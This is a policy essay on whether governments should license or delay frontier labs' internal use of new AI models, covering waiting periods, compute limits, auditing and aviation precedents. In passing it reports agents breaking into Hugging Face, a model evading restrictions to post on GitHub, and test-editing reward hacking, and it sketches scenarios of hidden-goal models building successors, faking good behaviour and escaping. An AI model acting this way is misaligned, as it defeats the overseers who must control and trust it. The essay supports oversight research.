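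Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, supports this reading. The recital exempts a provider's own model used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe could well be essential to that product.

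The argument is weaker for an experimental model, because the Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. OpenAI could say that this exemption covered its hacking evaluation. The exemption may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the intrusion, since OpenAI was by then offering Sol to customers.

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the EU, and concluded that most definitions of "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. A company therefore can't safely assume that an internal model is exempt, though a regulator might lose that argument in court.

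Even on Andrš's reading, the AI Act would require a lab to manage and report the risks of its internal models, but not to get permission before using one model to build the next.

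## The case for barring or delaying internal use

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that Congress make frontier labs wait two or three months before they use a new model to help build better ones, and said that Anthropic would try a two-week wait on its own. Other writers want longer waits, and the strictest rule would keep AI out of AI research altogether. A licence that covered only release would not impose any of these limits on internal use.

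### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law with five elements. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quote the main provisions:

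1. Risk assessment requirements. A company would assess the risks, including those from poor alignment, monitoring and security, each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It would also publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public".
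3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and check that it follows them.
4. A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
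5. Pacing the frontier. Once models passed certain levels of capability, the government would stop companies from training or deploying them unless safety and security had improved to match.

This power to block goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which required the government to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now asks for an administrative process with rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and a risk could be unacceptable without being imminent. Officials could presumably stop a lab from using a model whose main danger is that it would help build a more dangerous one. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

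Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power to block but sees huge problems with it. He expects disputes over which models to block, because nobody can yet assess the risks reliably. He would still rather have officials judge the risks than leave each company to judge its own work.

The speed limit, the newest part of Amodei's plan, would let a lab automate as much research as it liked with older models but make it wait before using its newest one this way. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At the harmless end, labs have for years used AI to write code that filters data or to make their chips' arithmetic more efficient. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, without any human intervening or understanding what happened. He thinks models may soon be able to do this and that no company should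 let them.

### Anthropic's two-week trial

Each time Anthropic finishes a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before its researchers can use that model to make later ones more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The wording also seems to let staff use the model for ordinary tasks, such as repairing a billing system, from the first day. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, so Anthropic could drop it.

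Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days in law but won't adopt one without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He thinks a company that might be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Lifland views the two-week trial more favourably because it lets a lab practise the technique. Two weeks is long enough to discover which tasks are hard to classify, which would be useful to know before Congress writes a longer wait into law.

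Another of Anthropic's voluntary steps works against this one. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse. If it finishes a model during that pause, its researchers could start using the model to build a successor after two weeks, while the public might wait months.

### What the extra time is for

Supporters of a delay want to study a model before it can influence the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on an AI Futures Project blog, describes a scenario in which a lab lets a model with hidden bad goals take over its research, and the model builds a successor that shares those goals and is powerful enough to seize control from humans. Testers might examine the successor before release, but by then it could be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, or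 escape. The lab's last good chance to intervene was when it gave the first model the research job.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) believes labs could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because that year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones.

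It isn't clear how long a lab needs to find a serious fault. OpenAI took nearly two months after the first warning sign to link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. A careful team with no other work would probably have been faster, but the episode suggests that two weeks of testing can miss a lot.

Delaying internal use could also let the public see new capabilities sooner. At present a lab usually uses a new model internally before selling it. If it couldn't yet use the model for research, it would still want the revenue, so customers might get the model before the lab's own researchers did. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" in its plan *How to pace the US frontier*. Outside scientists could study the model, businesses could strengthen their defences, and legislators would know roughly what to expect. But attackers would get the model too. Competitors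 could also use it in their own research or train on its answers, which *Beware delaying public deployment* treats as perhaps the biggest downside of early release.

This argument is a problem for supporters of a licence that covers only release, because the longer a regulator takes to approve a model, the further the lab can get with it in private. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against delaying release unless the government also slows development and internal use, and lists California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act among the laws that may do harm in this way. Its author thinks the benefits of releasing current models outweigh the risk of misuse. That judgement is much harder to defend for a model that could help somebody make a virus, and the author accepts that delaying the first such models would probably reduce the danger in the short term.

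One practical advantage of a fixed wait over a licence is that nobody has to certify the model as safe. The regulator needs to know when the lab finished training the model and what the lab has used it for since. The AI Futures Project adds that rules based on risk assessments give a hostile government more room to punish a company it dislikes. But a fixed wait ends on schedule even if the tests went badly. Amodei's plan addresses this by combining the wait with a power to block, so that evaluators have time to find problems and officials can act on them.

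### The proposals, from strictest to mildest

The AI Futures Project mentions a total ban on AI in AI research as the extreme case. Engineers could still train models and run experiments on them, but they would have to write the code and analyse the results themselves. Labs also use models to grade other models' answers during training and to produce training data, so a drafter would have to decide whether the ban covers those uses. The ban would affect Anthropic immediately, since Claude writes most of its code. ControlAI's British bill would come close to such a ban by making automated AI research a crime. The AI Futures Project prefers a measure that a country could sustain for longer.

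**Only publicly released models.** In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes letting labs use a model for internal research only after they have released it to everyone. He calculates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model averaged about five points ahead of its best public one on the index METR used to measure the company's progress. Including the weeks when Fable was offline, the average gap was 5.4 points. He concedes that his rule wouldn't slow the labs enough by itself, but thinks it is clear and would cost them little revenue.

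The length of this wait depends on the lab. It could use a model for AI research immediately if it released the model on the day training finished, but never if it kept the model private. The rule therefore gives an impatient lab a reason to release a model before its safeguards are ready. A release licence would solve that problem and fit well with the rule, because a regulator that refused the release would also keep the model out of research. A statute would still have to define "released". Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale but not Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and Congress would have to say whether the company's researchers could use Mythos 5 once Fable 5 was on sale.

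**Only models at least nine months old.** The AI Futures Project's best guess is that labs should do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos in internal use on 24 February, so under this rule its researchers could have started using it for AI research in late November at the latest. (For most models this wait would be longer than Brinton's. His rule is stricter only for models that a lab holds back for longer than nine months or never releases.)

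The AI Futures Project also considers a limit based on a model's score on a capability index instead of its age. A score would track the danger more closely, but it would be easier to fake than a date, because a lab could train a model to do badly on the test. The group would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

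**No internal use until some days after filing.** Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) would restrict more activities than the other proposals. During the wait, a lab could use a new model only for safety testing, not to write product code or draft emails. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90.

The lab would take a checkpoint during training and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the weights. It would send the hash to an auditor, who would record the date without needing to see the weights. After the wait, staff could use only that exact checkpoint. The lab could keep training in the meantime and file later checkpoints, so staff would always use a version at least 10 days old.

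Wang decided against also blocking further training during the wait, because a block would give labs a reason to select fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better training methods during the block and could apply them all at once afterwards, which might produce a sudden jump in capability.

Wang's rule would cover a family of models as soon as one checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Otherwise, a lab could improve its models in many small steps, none of them big enough to trigger the rule. Amodei's "significantly greater capabilities" would need a similar reference point. In an emergency, Wang would let the auditor approve early use of one named checkpoint to stop a harmful model that was already causing damage.

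She expects the wait to grow because some faults take longer to appear, such as those that emerge only when many agents work together or when a model retains information from earlier tasks.

Amodei's waiting period forbids the least of the five, since a lab could use a new model for anything except improving the capabilities of later ones. But it is much longer than Wang's initial 10 days, so a lab that cared mainly about research would find Wang's rule less burdensome at first.

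### A lab that finishes a model every 90 days

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. It has built models A, B, C and D, has just finished E, and will spend the next 90 days building F. The table shows the best model its researchers could use for that work if the same wait applied to every model.

| Wait after training | Best model for work on F | When researchers may first use E |
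|---|---|---|
| None | E for 90 days | At once |
| 14 days | D for 14 days, then E for 76 | After 14 days |
| 60 days | D for 60 days, then E for 30 | After 60 days |
| 90 days | D for all 90 days | When the lab finishes F |
| 270 days | B for all 90 days | When the lab finishes H |

With a 14-day wait, the newest model is available for 84 percent of the time the lab spends on F. With a 60-day wait, it is available for a third of that time, and with a 90-day wait, it is not available at all. Under the nine-month rule, researchers work with a model three generations older than the lab's best. Each model is still the best one allowed for 90 days, but a longer wait makes that period start later.

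The wait also limits how fast models could build one another in a chain. If E builds F, F can't start building its own successor until F's wait is over. Even if building a model took no time, a chain could have at most 26 links a year with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days, four with 90 days and one with 270 days. In that sense, Amodei's proposal is a speed limit, with little effect on labs that move slowly.

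This is also why the AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt rapid self-improvement could accept such a rule. If the lab in the example finished only one model a year, a 90-day wait would keep the newest model out of research for about a quarter of the year. If it finished one every 30 days, the same wait would keep its researchers three models behind.

The argument is sound, but the rule would still burden a slow lab. AI can be a very useful assistant without setting off a runaway loop. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that labs would be worse off without their best assistant.

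### How much time a wait would buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of each wait. He looked at two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates their work, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar jobs.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
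|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how fast AI will automate research. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait applies to every small model improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably gain less time.

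Häggström makes a cruder estimate for the 14-day wait. If six more generations of Claude remain before humans lose the ability to stop AI, and nothing else advances during the waits, six 14-day waits would delay that loss by 84 days. Lifland's figures are lower, presumably because a real lab would keep working with its people and older models during each wait.

On either estimate, the two-week trial would add very little time, even if Anthropic made it permanent. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add more, but still less than six months on Lifland's figures, and in September Amodei wanted an extra year or two. Amodei would let an agency extend the wait, and his other principles might add more time. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small.

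Lifland also modelled Anthropic's decision to start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late. He estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because most of the company's work continues in the meantime. The delay isn't quite comparable to the 14-day wait, which would apply to each new model rather than just once. But if Lifland is roughly right, a regulator that held up training runs and ignored internal research would gain much less time than the delays suggest.

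### Limits on computing power and on risk

The nine-month rule is one of four options in the AI Futures Project's plan. The group suggests starting with the simplest, then moving to rules that would work better but need more preparation.

Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would leave none for frontier training. People could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and a company that saw the pause coming could generate training data in advance. The group regards the pause as a stopgap.

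After that, the government would choose between the nine-month rule and a limit on computing power. Under the limit, a company might have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from other research, so the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share. It could still use that share for capability research, but publishing the work would help its competitors. The group would start with a safety share of perhaps 5 percent, in case much of it went to capability research anyway.

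Compared with this limit, the nine-month rule would allow faster progress while models are weaker and slow it more as they become stronger. This counts in the rule's favour because the group thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research.

The last option is a cap on risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below 1 percent a month. A company could then go faster by making its models safer, for instance by choosing a less efficient design that is easier to monitor. The group chose 1 percent as an example, and the figure is alarmingly high. If three companies each ran that risk independently for a year and a half, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42 percent. The group called a risk cap its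 best guess at the ideal system, provided that competent assessors exist. By December, Lifland preferred limits on computing power to rules, such as Amodei's fifth principle, that require a company to show its safety has kept up with its capabilities.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company already starts a model in a sealed research environment and requires a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, then another before release. This approach fits the danger better than a fixed wait because a worrying model can stay in the research environment for as long as necessary. But OpenAI carries out the reviews itself, under the supervision of a board committee. It also uses models within the research environment, so it isn't clear that the first review would keep a new model from helping with AI research.

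*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes instead that labs be free to use their newest models internally, but have to offer them to researchers at other labs as well. That would remove much of the commercial reason for keeping a powerful model private. Labs clearly value keeping their models from competitors. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI staff had used Anthropic's coding tool in the run-up to GPT-5. But sharing would give every lab the best available research assistant at once, which might well speed up the whole industry.

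*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the government prepare now and intervene only if it has to. Officials would define the point at which automated AI research is likely to create severe risks. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The group, mostly from the Institute for Progress think tank, isn't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. Its approach avoids restricting labs for a danger that may never arrive, but it depends on officials noticing in time that a company has passed that point, which would require far more information about the labs' internal work than they have now.

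## The case against a bar on internal use

A bar on internal use would apply to the people who look for a model's faults as well as those who build its successor. Its opponents say that safety work would suffer, that nobody can draw a clear line between safety research and other research, and that a regulator couldn't tell whether a lab was complying. Much of their case draws on writers who favour some kind of delay and have tried to work out rules for it.

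### Work that needs the newest model

The only way to find out how a model behaves is to run it, so the main proposals allow testing, though the AI Futures Project might give up that exemption to keep its rule simple. But tests differ from ordinary work. OpenAI learned during internal use that an unreleased model would get around its restrictions to post results on GitHub, and only then created a test based on that failure. If staff could only test a new model, its first long stretch of real work might be for customers.

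That is a good objection to a total ban and to Wang's rule, which would at first limit a new model to safety testing. It is a weak objection to Amodei's waiting period, because staff could still use the model for ordinary jobs, such as answering support requests, from the first day.

Safety researchers also want to use the best models available. The Institute for Progress cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days improved it by 23 percent. A safety team that had to work with a nine-month-old model could lose a lot of that help. But this was one project with two human competitors, and much safety research doesn't produce a numerical result that is as easy to grade. A model that had hidden goals would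 also be poorly suited to researching them.

Monitoring raises a similar problem. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants to use AI to monitor AI, so that well-behaved models stay ahead of badly behaved ones. A lab that could use only old models as monitors might miss what a newer one was doing. A nine-month waiting period would also keep newer models out of research, so the old monitors would mostly watch old models, but the problem would remain for models under test, like those that broke into Hugging Face. An exemption for monitoring would be fairly easy to write, since a monitor needs to read what other models do but doesn't need to change the lab's training code. According to Zvi, Barak's plan would itself need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

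Defenders need strong models too. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If a rival released a model that could find new kinds of software flaws, a lab would want to use its own newest model to find such flaws in its systems before thieves did. Anthropic's 14-day trial exempts security work, and a law could do the same.

A badly drafted rule could also lock out the people who have to repair a fault. In June the export order barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from a model whose safeguards the government wanted fixed. A waiting period would restrict uses rather than people, so nobody would lose access because of their nationality. Retraining would be harder to accommodate. If a new model lies about its work, the lab may need to train a corrected version, perhaps using the faulty model to find bad examples in the data.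 The corrected version will probably be more useful as well as more honest. A law would have to allow such repairs during the waiting period, which would give labs a reason to describe other projects as repairs.

### Safety research or capability research?

Suppose a model cheats on programming tasks by editing the tests it is supposed to pass. A safety team builds a detector for this, and the lab uses it during training to stop rewarding cheating. The next model is more honest, and it is also a better programmer because it could earn rewards only by solving the problems. The detector counts as both safety research and capability research, and no one could tell from its code why the team built it.

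A law could classify work by its purpose or by its effect. Anthropic's trial uses purpose, but a team that sincerely aims to improve safety can still speed up the next model. A test based on effect would cover such work, but the effect may not be known until the lab trains its next model, after the wait is over. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and the company will always know more about the work than its regulator does.

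The group would avoid the problem by making companies publish what they do with the share of their computing power reserved for safety. The regulator would then only need to check whether a company has published the work.

However, publication could make the safety research worse. A team that must publish its code won't want to experiment with the lab's best training methods, because the code would reveal them. It may study an outdated system instead, and its findings may not apply to the current one. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold certain code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and ensure that the company still published any capability advance. This means they would still have to identify capability research, but only in disputed cases.

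Some safety work is also dangerous to publish. A detailed paper on how a lab's monitors catch misbehaving agents could help people evade those monitors, and perhaps help later models trained on the paper do the same. A company also gives up little of its advantage if it publishes a discovery a year late, so the law would need to require publication within weeks.

Alternatively, the AI Futures Project would let companies keep their safety work private and have auditors estimate how much each company would gain by using the findings in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the required safety share. The gain could be large. In one of the group's simulations, a company uses 25 percent of its computing power for published safety research and 5 percent for capabilities. The group assumed the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent for capabilities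 would, in effect doubling the computing power for capabilities.

A drafter could also restrict what the new model can access. During the wait, the model could test other models, read logs and look for security flaws, but it could not access the code or data for the next training run. A researcher might still read its safety analysis and think of a better training method. But the restriction would block the most direct way for a model to tamper with its successor, and the lab's access controls could enforce it without anyone judging a project's purpose.

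The boundary around safety research matters more as the wait gets longer. A lab that mislabels a project as safety research gets to use the new model for it two weeks early under a 14-day wait, and nine months early under the nine-month rule. Labs would therefore be more tempted to call everything safety research under the nine-month rule.

### Can outsiders check what a lab does internally?

Anyone can see whether a company is selling a model, and a regulator can buy a subscription, but outsiders can't see internal use. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next pretraining run. Amodei's essay also doesn't mention anyone checking the 14-day wait or logging which jobs use the new model. The one indirect check on the pretraining delay is that Anthropic had already disclosed it in October, in the filing for its stock-market listing, where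 a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches, a harsh critic of the company, accepts for this reason that Anthropic did move something. But securities law would be a slow and clumsy way to enforce a two-week rule.

Embedded auditors could see much more. Amodei wants them to check training processes as well as finished models. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit on the lowest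 of three tiers, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Auditors with METR's access could probably catch a lab that routinely ignored a waiting period by comparing the date a model finished training with the records of its use, then interviewing staff. They would probably miss a few requests in a busy week. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier lab at all, and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. The restriction on model architecture is also awkward, because a lab might design a better architecture with the model it isn't supposed to use.

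Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a narrower standard, under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Congress could fix the lack of authority by making access compulsory and letting the government choose the auditors. Finding enough people who understand frontier labs and have no friends working there would be much harder.

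Even a thorough audit may leave the public with little to examine. In the summary of its autumn assessment, published in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that readers must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. This should be a smaller problem for a waiting period, because an auditor would not need to reveal how the company trains a model to report whether researchers had used it too early.

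Filing a fingerprint of a model's weights, as Wang proposes, proves that the model existed by a certain date. A lab under the nine-month rule could use one to prove that its researchers' model was old enough. But a fingerprint can't prove that the lab isn't running a newer, unfiled model on another server, or show what anyone uses a model for. Compressing a model so that it needs less computing power also changes the fingerprint, so the lab would have to file each version, and inspectors would need to check which one was running. The AI Futures Project suggests doing such checks with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can verify the software inside them. It thinks a company would struggle to defeat them without physically tampering with its own data centre.

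Compute accounting means checking how a company divides its computing power among customers, training and research. Auditors could examine company records or monitor traffic on the data centre's network, though monitoring might expose users' data. They would have a good chance of catching a hidden training run, or thousands of agents running experiments day and night, but they would miss a senior researcher asking the new model which of ten experiments to try, because a valuable answer may need hardly any computing power. A company could also move work outside the company by having a contractor generate training data with the released model and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

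Some of these tools still need development. IFP wants industry and CAISI, the government's testing centre, to lead a consortium that would build prototypes and a fully verifiable data centre. An international rule would need such tools more than a domestic one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict dangerous AI research, and make verification a key part of it because the parties don't trust each other. For a domestic rule, the AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough.

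Whistleblowers can report things that no log records, such as a manager's instruction to label a capability project as safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh, protecting whistleblowers by law and interviewing them might be enough to verify how a company divides its computing power. Whistleblowing works best against a policy that many employees know about. A small team might keep quiet, particularly if its members own shares in the company. Employees who honestly disagree about whether a project counts as safety research may have nothing clear to report. And as AI does more of the research, fewer people will know what happened.

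A regulator could enforce a waiting period against the large-scale use that a runaway loop would probably need, but would have to rely mostly on good faith for small requests. On day 10 of a 60-day wait, a researcher might ask the new model to improve the data filter for the next training run. The lab has filed the model's fingerprint, and the job uses too little computing power to notice. An auditor would find the request only by searching the logs, and might not recognise it as prohibited if the researcher had described the filter as a safety measure. If 5,000 copies of the model worked on the next training run for a month, however, the compute records would include a large unexplained workload, the logs would contain extensive records of the work, and dozens of employees would probably know about it.

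### Two or three days from a six-week delay

Opponents can also ask whether slowing a lab gains enough time to justify the trouble. Lifland's median estimate was that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining gained only two to three days.

The estimate comes from a computer simulation of how AI speeds up AI research. IFP explains that such models usually distinguish AI's skill at software engineering, which includes writing code for experiments and training runs, from its "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth trying. As AI improves at both, research goes faster and produces better AI. Lifland can add a delay to the simulation and compare the dates on which AI reaches a given level. The results vary widely with the assumptions, so he reports the median.

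During the delay, staff continue to improve training methods, data and existing models, and the new run can use what they have learned when it finally starts. A rough calculation helps to explain how six weeks can turn into so little. If getting the next model six weeks late makes research 6 percent slower for six weeks, the lab loses 6 percent of 42 days, or about two and a half days. (The 6 percent is only an illustration that fits Lifland's result.)

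Waiting periods still have some use, because they keep each new model out of the research itself. A year's delay in pretraining would probably gain more than the three weeks implied by scaling up the estimate, because researchers would eventually find it hard to make further progress without a new base model.

The estimate also leaves out what a company does with the time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and the company will extend the delay if that work isn't good enough by January. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal, the six weeks will have been worthwhile even if the next dangerous capability arrives only three days later. If many of those staff came from capability research, that capability may arrive later than the simulated estimate.

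Lifland's figures for waiting periods depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research. IFP notes that, as of August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking had found no recent acceleration in AI capabilities, although Anthropic's own measurements had. METR's later assessment supports Anthropic's measurements, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier in response. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group went slightly too far, but still puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 not far below 50 percent. If that milestone is about a year away, two or three days is less than 1 percent of the remaining time.

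### Internal use with assessment and reporting

Opponents of a bar still need a way to handle a dangerous internal model. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research would let labs use their newest models under several layers of control, in the hope that each layer catches what the others miss.

Before staff use a model, the company would test whether it schemes and whether the company could control it if it did. It would describe the model's abilities, test results and safeguards in a system card, and share this with selected employees and government agencies. Employees would get access according to need, and some might need a security clearance. An oversight board and a dedicated team would supervise internal use through technical monitoring and human review. The company would also agree emergency plans with the government, which might offer energy or better security in return for information.

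Stix and colleagues address these recommendations to companies, which are free to ignore them. The recommendations also work only if people act on what they find, and in June OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue despite an alert about its agents. Another internal committee might have made the same decision. If OpenAI had also been required to send the alert to an outside body, someone with no stake in the evaluation could have objected.

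IFP would put more of the reporting into law by having Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year, several times its present budget, and would advise senior officials directly. According to Zvi, Apollo has also called for reports to the government on how much of the research process AI now carries out. Such reports would usefully add to the risk summaries California already requires, because officials need to know how far research is automated before they can judge whether a waiting period would do more good than harm.

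IFP stops short of a bar because of its criteria for near-term policy. A measure should do little harm, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never arrives. It should also avoid penalising cautious companies or creating powers that a government is likely to misuse. A nine-month rule does badly on the first criterion, since labs would lose the use of their best models for research even if no runaway loop was possible. A two-week wait does much better, and it would give regulators practice in enforcing such rules.

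Zvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that they would restrain a company that wanted to game them. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework for California's law while keeping a different policy for its real decisions. A lab could file a careful report on a worrying model and keep using the model unless someone had the power to stop the lab.

Officials may not have long to agree on the threshold beyond which IFP would have the government step in. IFP cites data in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. If officials spent a year agreeing on a threshold and another year writing the rules, models could by the end handle tasks roughly ten times as long as at the start.

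## How aviation, medicine, nuclear power and pathogen research are licensed

Under American law, an aircraft maker needs the government's permission to fly its own prototype, years before it sells one. A drug company needs permission before it gives a new compound to its first volunteer, and a university needs a licence to keep plutonium or live anthrax bacteria even if it never sells anything. Requiring permission for the internal use of AI models would therefore have many precedents, though some fit AI much better than others.

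### Flying a prototype

The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption* makes it illegal to operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil aircraft* requires the certificate to be on board, and both rules apply whether or not the aircraft is sold.

A prototype aircraft can't get an ordinary airworthiness certificate because nobody has yet shown that its design meets the safety rules, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue it an experimental one. *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* (Code of Federal Regulations) allows this for research, for flights to show compliance with the rules, and for a few other purposes such as air racing. The applicant must state the purpose of the experiment, the estimated time or number of flights, and where the aircraft will fly (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

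The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft having experimental certificates* (2010) limits an experimental aircraft to the purpose on its certificate and keeps it in an assigned area until tests have shown that pilots can control it. The aircraft may not fly over densely populated areas without the FAA's permission, according to the aviation law firm Shackelford. The Code of Federal Regulations also limits certificates for research or compliance flights to three years before renewal.

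These conditions mainly protect people who never agreed to take part in the test. No official had set such conditions for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

To sell an aircraft, a manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which approves the factory's ability to reproduce it. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. Early on, the FAA decides which rules the design must meet and writes special conditions for novel features that existing rules don't cover. The FAA and the manufacturer then agree on how the manufacturer will show compliance. The manufacturer does much of the testing, while the FAA inspects the prototype and authorises and oversees the official flight tests. According to the FAA, certifying a new type can take five to nine years, and certifying an amended version of an existing type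 typically takes three to five.

### One in a billion

Aviation regulators also set a numerical safety target. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft, should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may be enough to cause it.

The 10^-9 figure applies to a single failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall goal is less than one accident caused by system failures in 10 million flight hours, or 10^-7 per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10^-9 per hour.

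The FAA has kept the probability figures that engineers worked out for Concorde, but it treats them as guidelines. A calculation that a failure is improbable isn't enough if experience shows that it can happen. For systems too complex to test in every state, manufacturers can offer evidence of a disciplined development process. For emergency lighting and some escape equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability, because too many things can lead to an evacuation.

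That last exception is useful for AI. Even if a regulator couldn't estimate the chance of a model escaping, it could inspect the safeguards and require that no single failed safeguard be enough to let the model out.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The FAA's certification service has a little over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to cover nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. Federal law lets it delegate some of its checks to manufacturers' employees. These employees can issue some airworthiness certificates, but they need the FAA's written approval before issuing an experimental one.

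Boeing's 737 MAX showed how this can fail. Its new software, MCAS, relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

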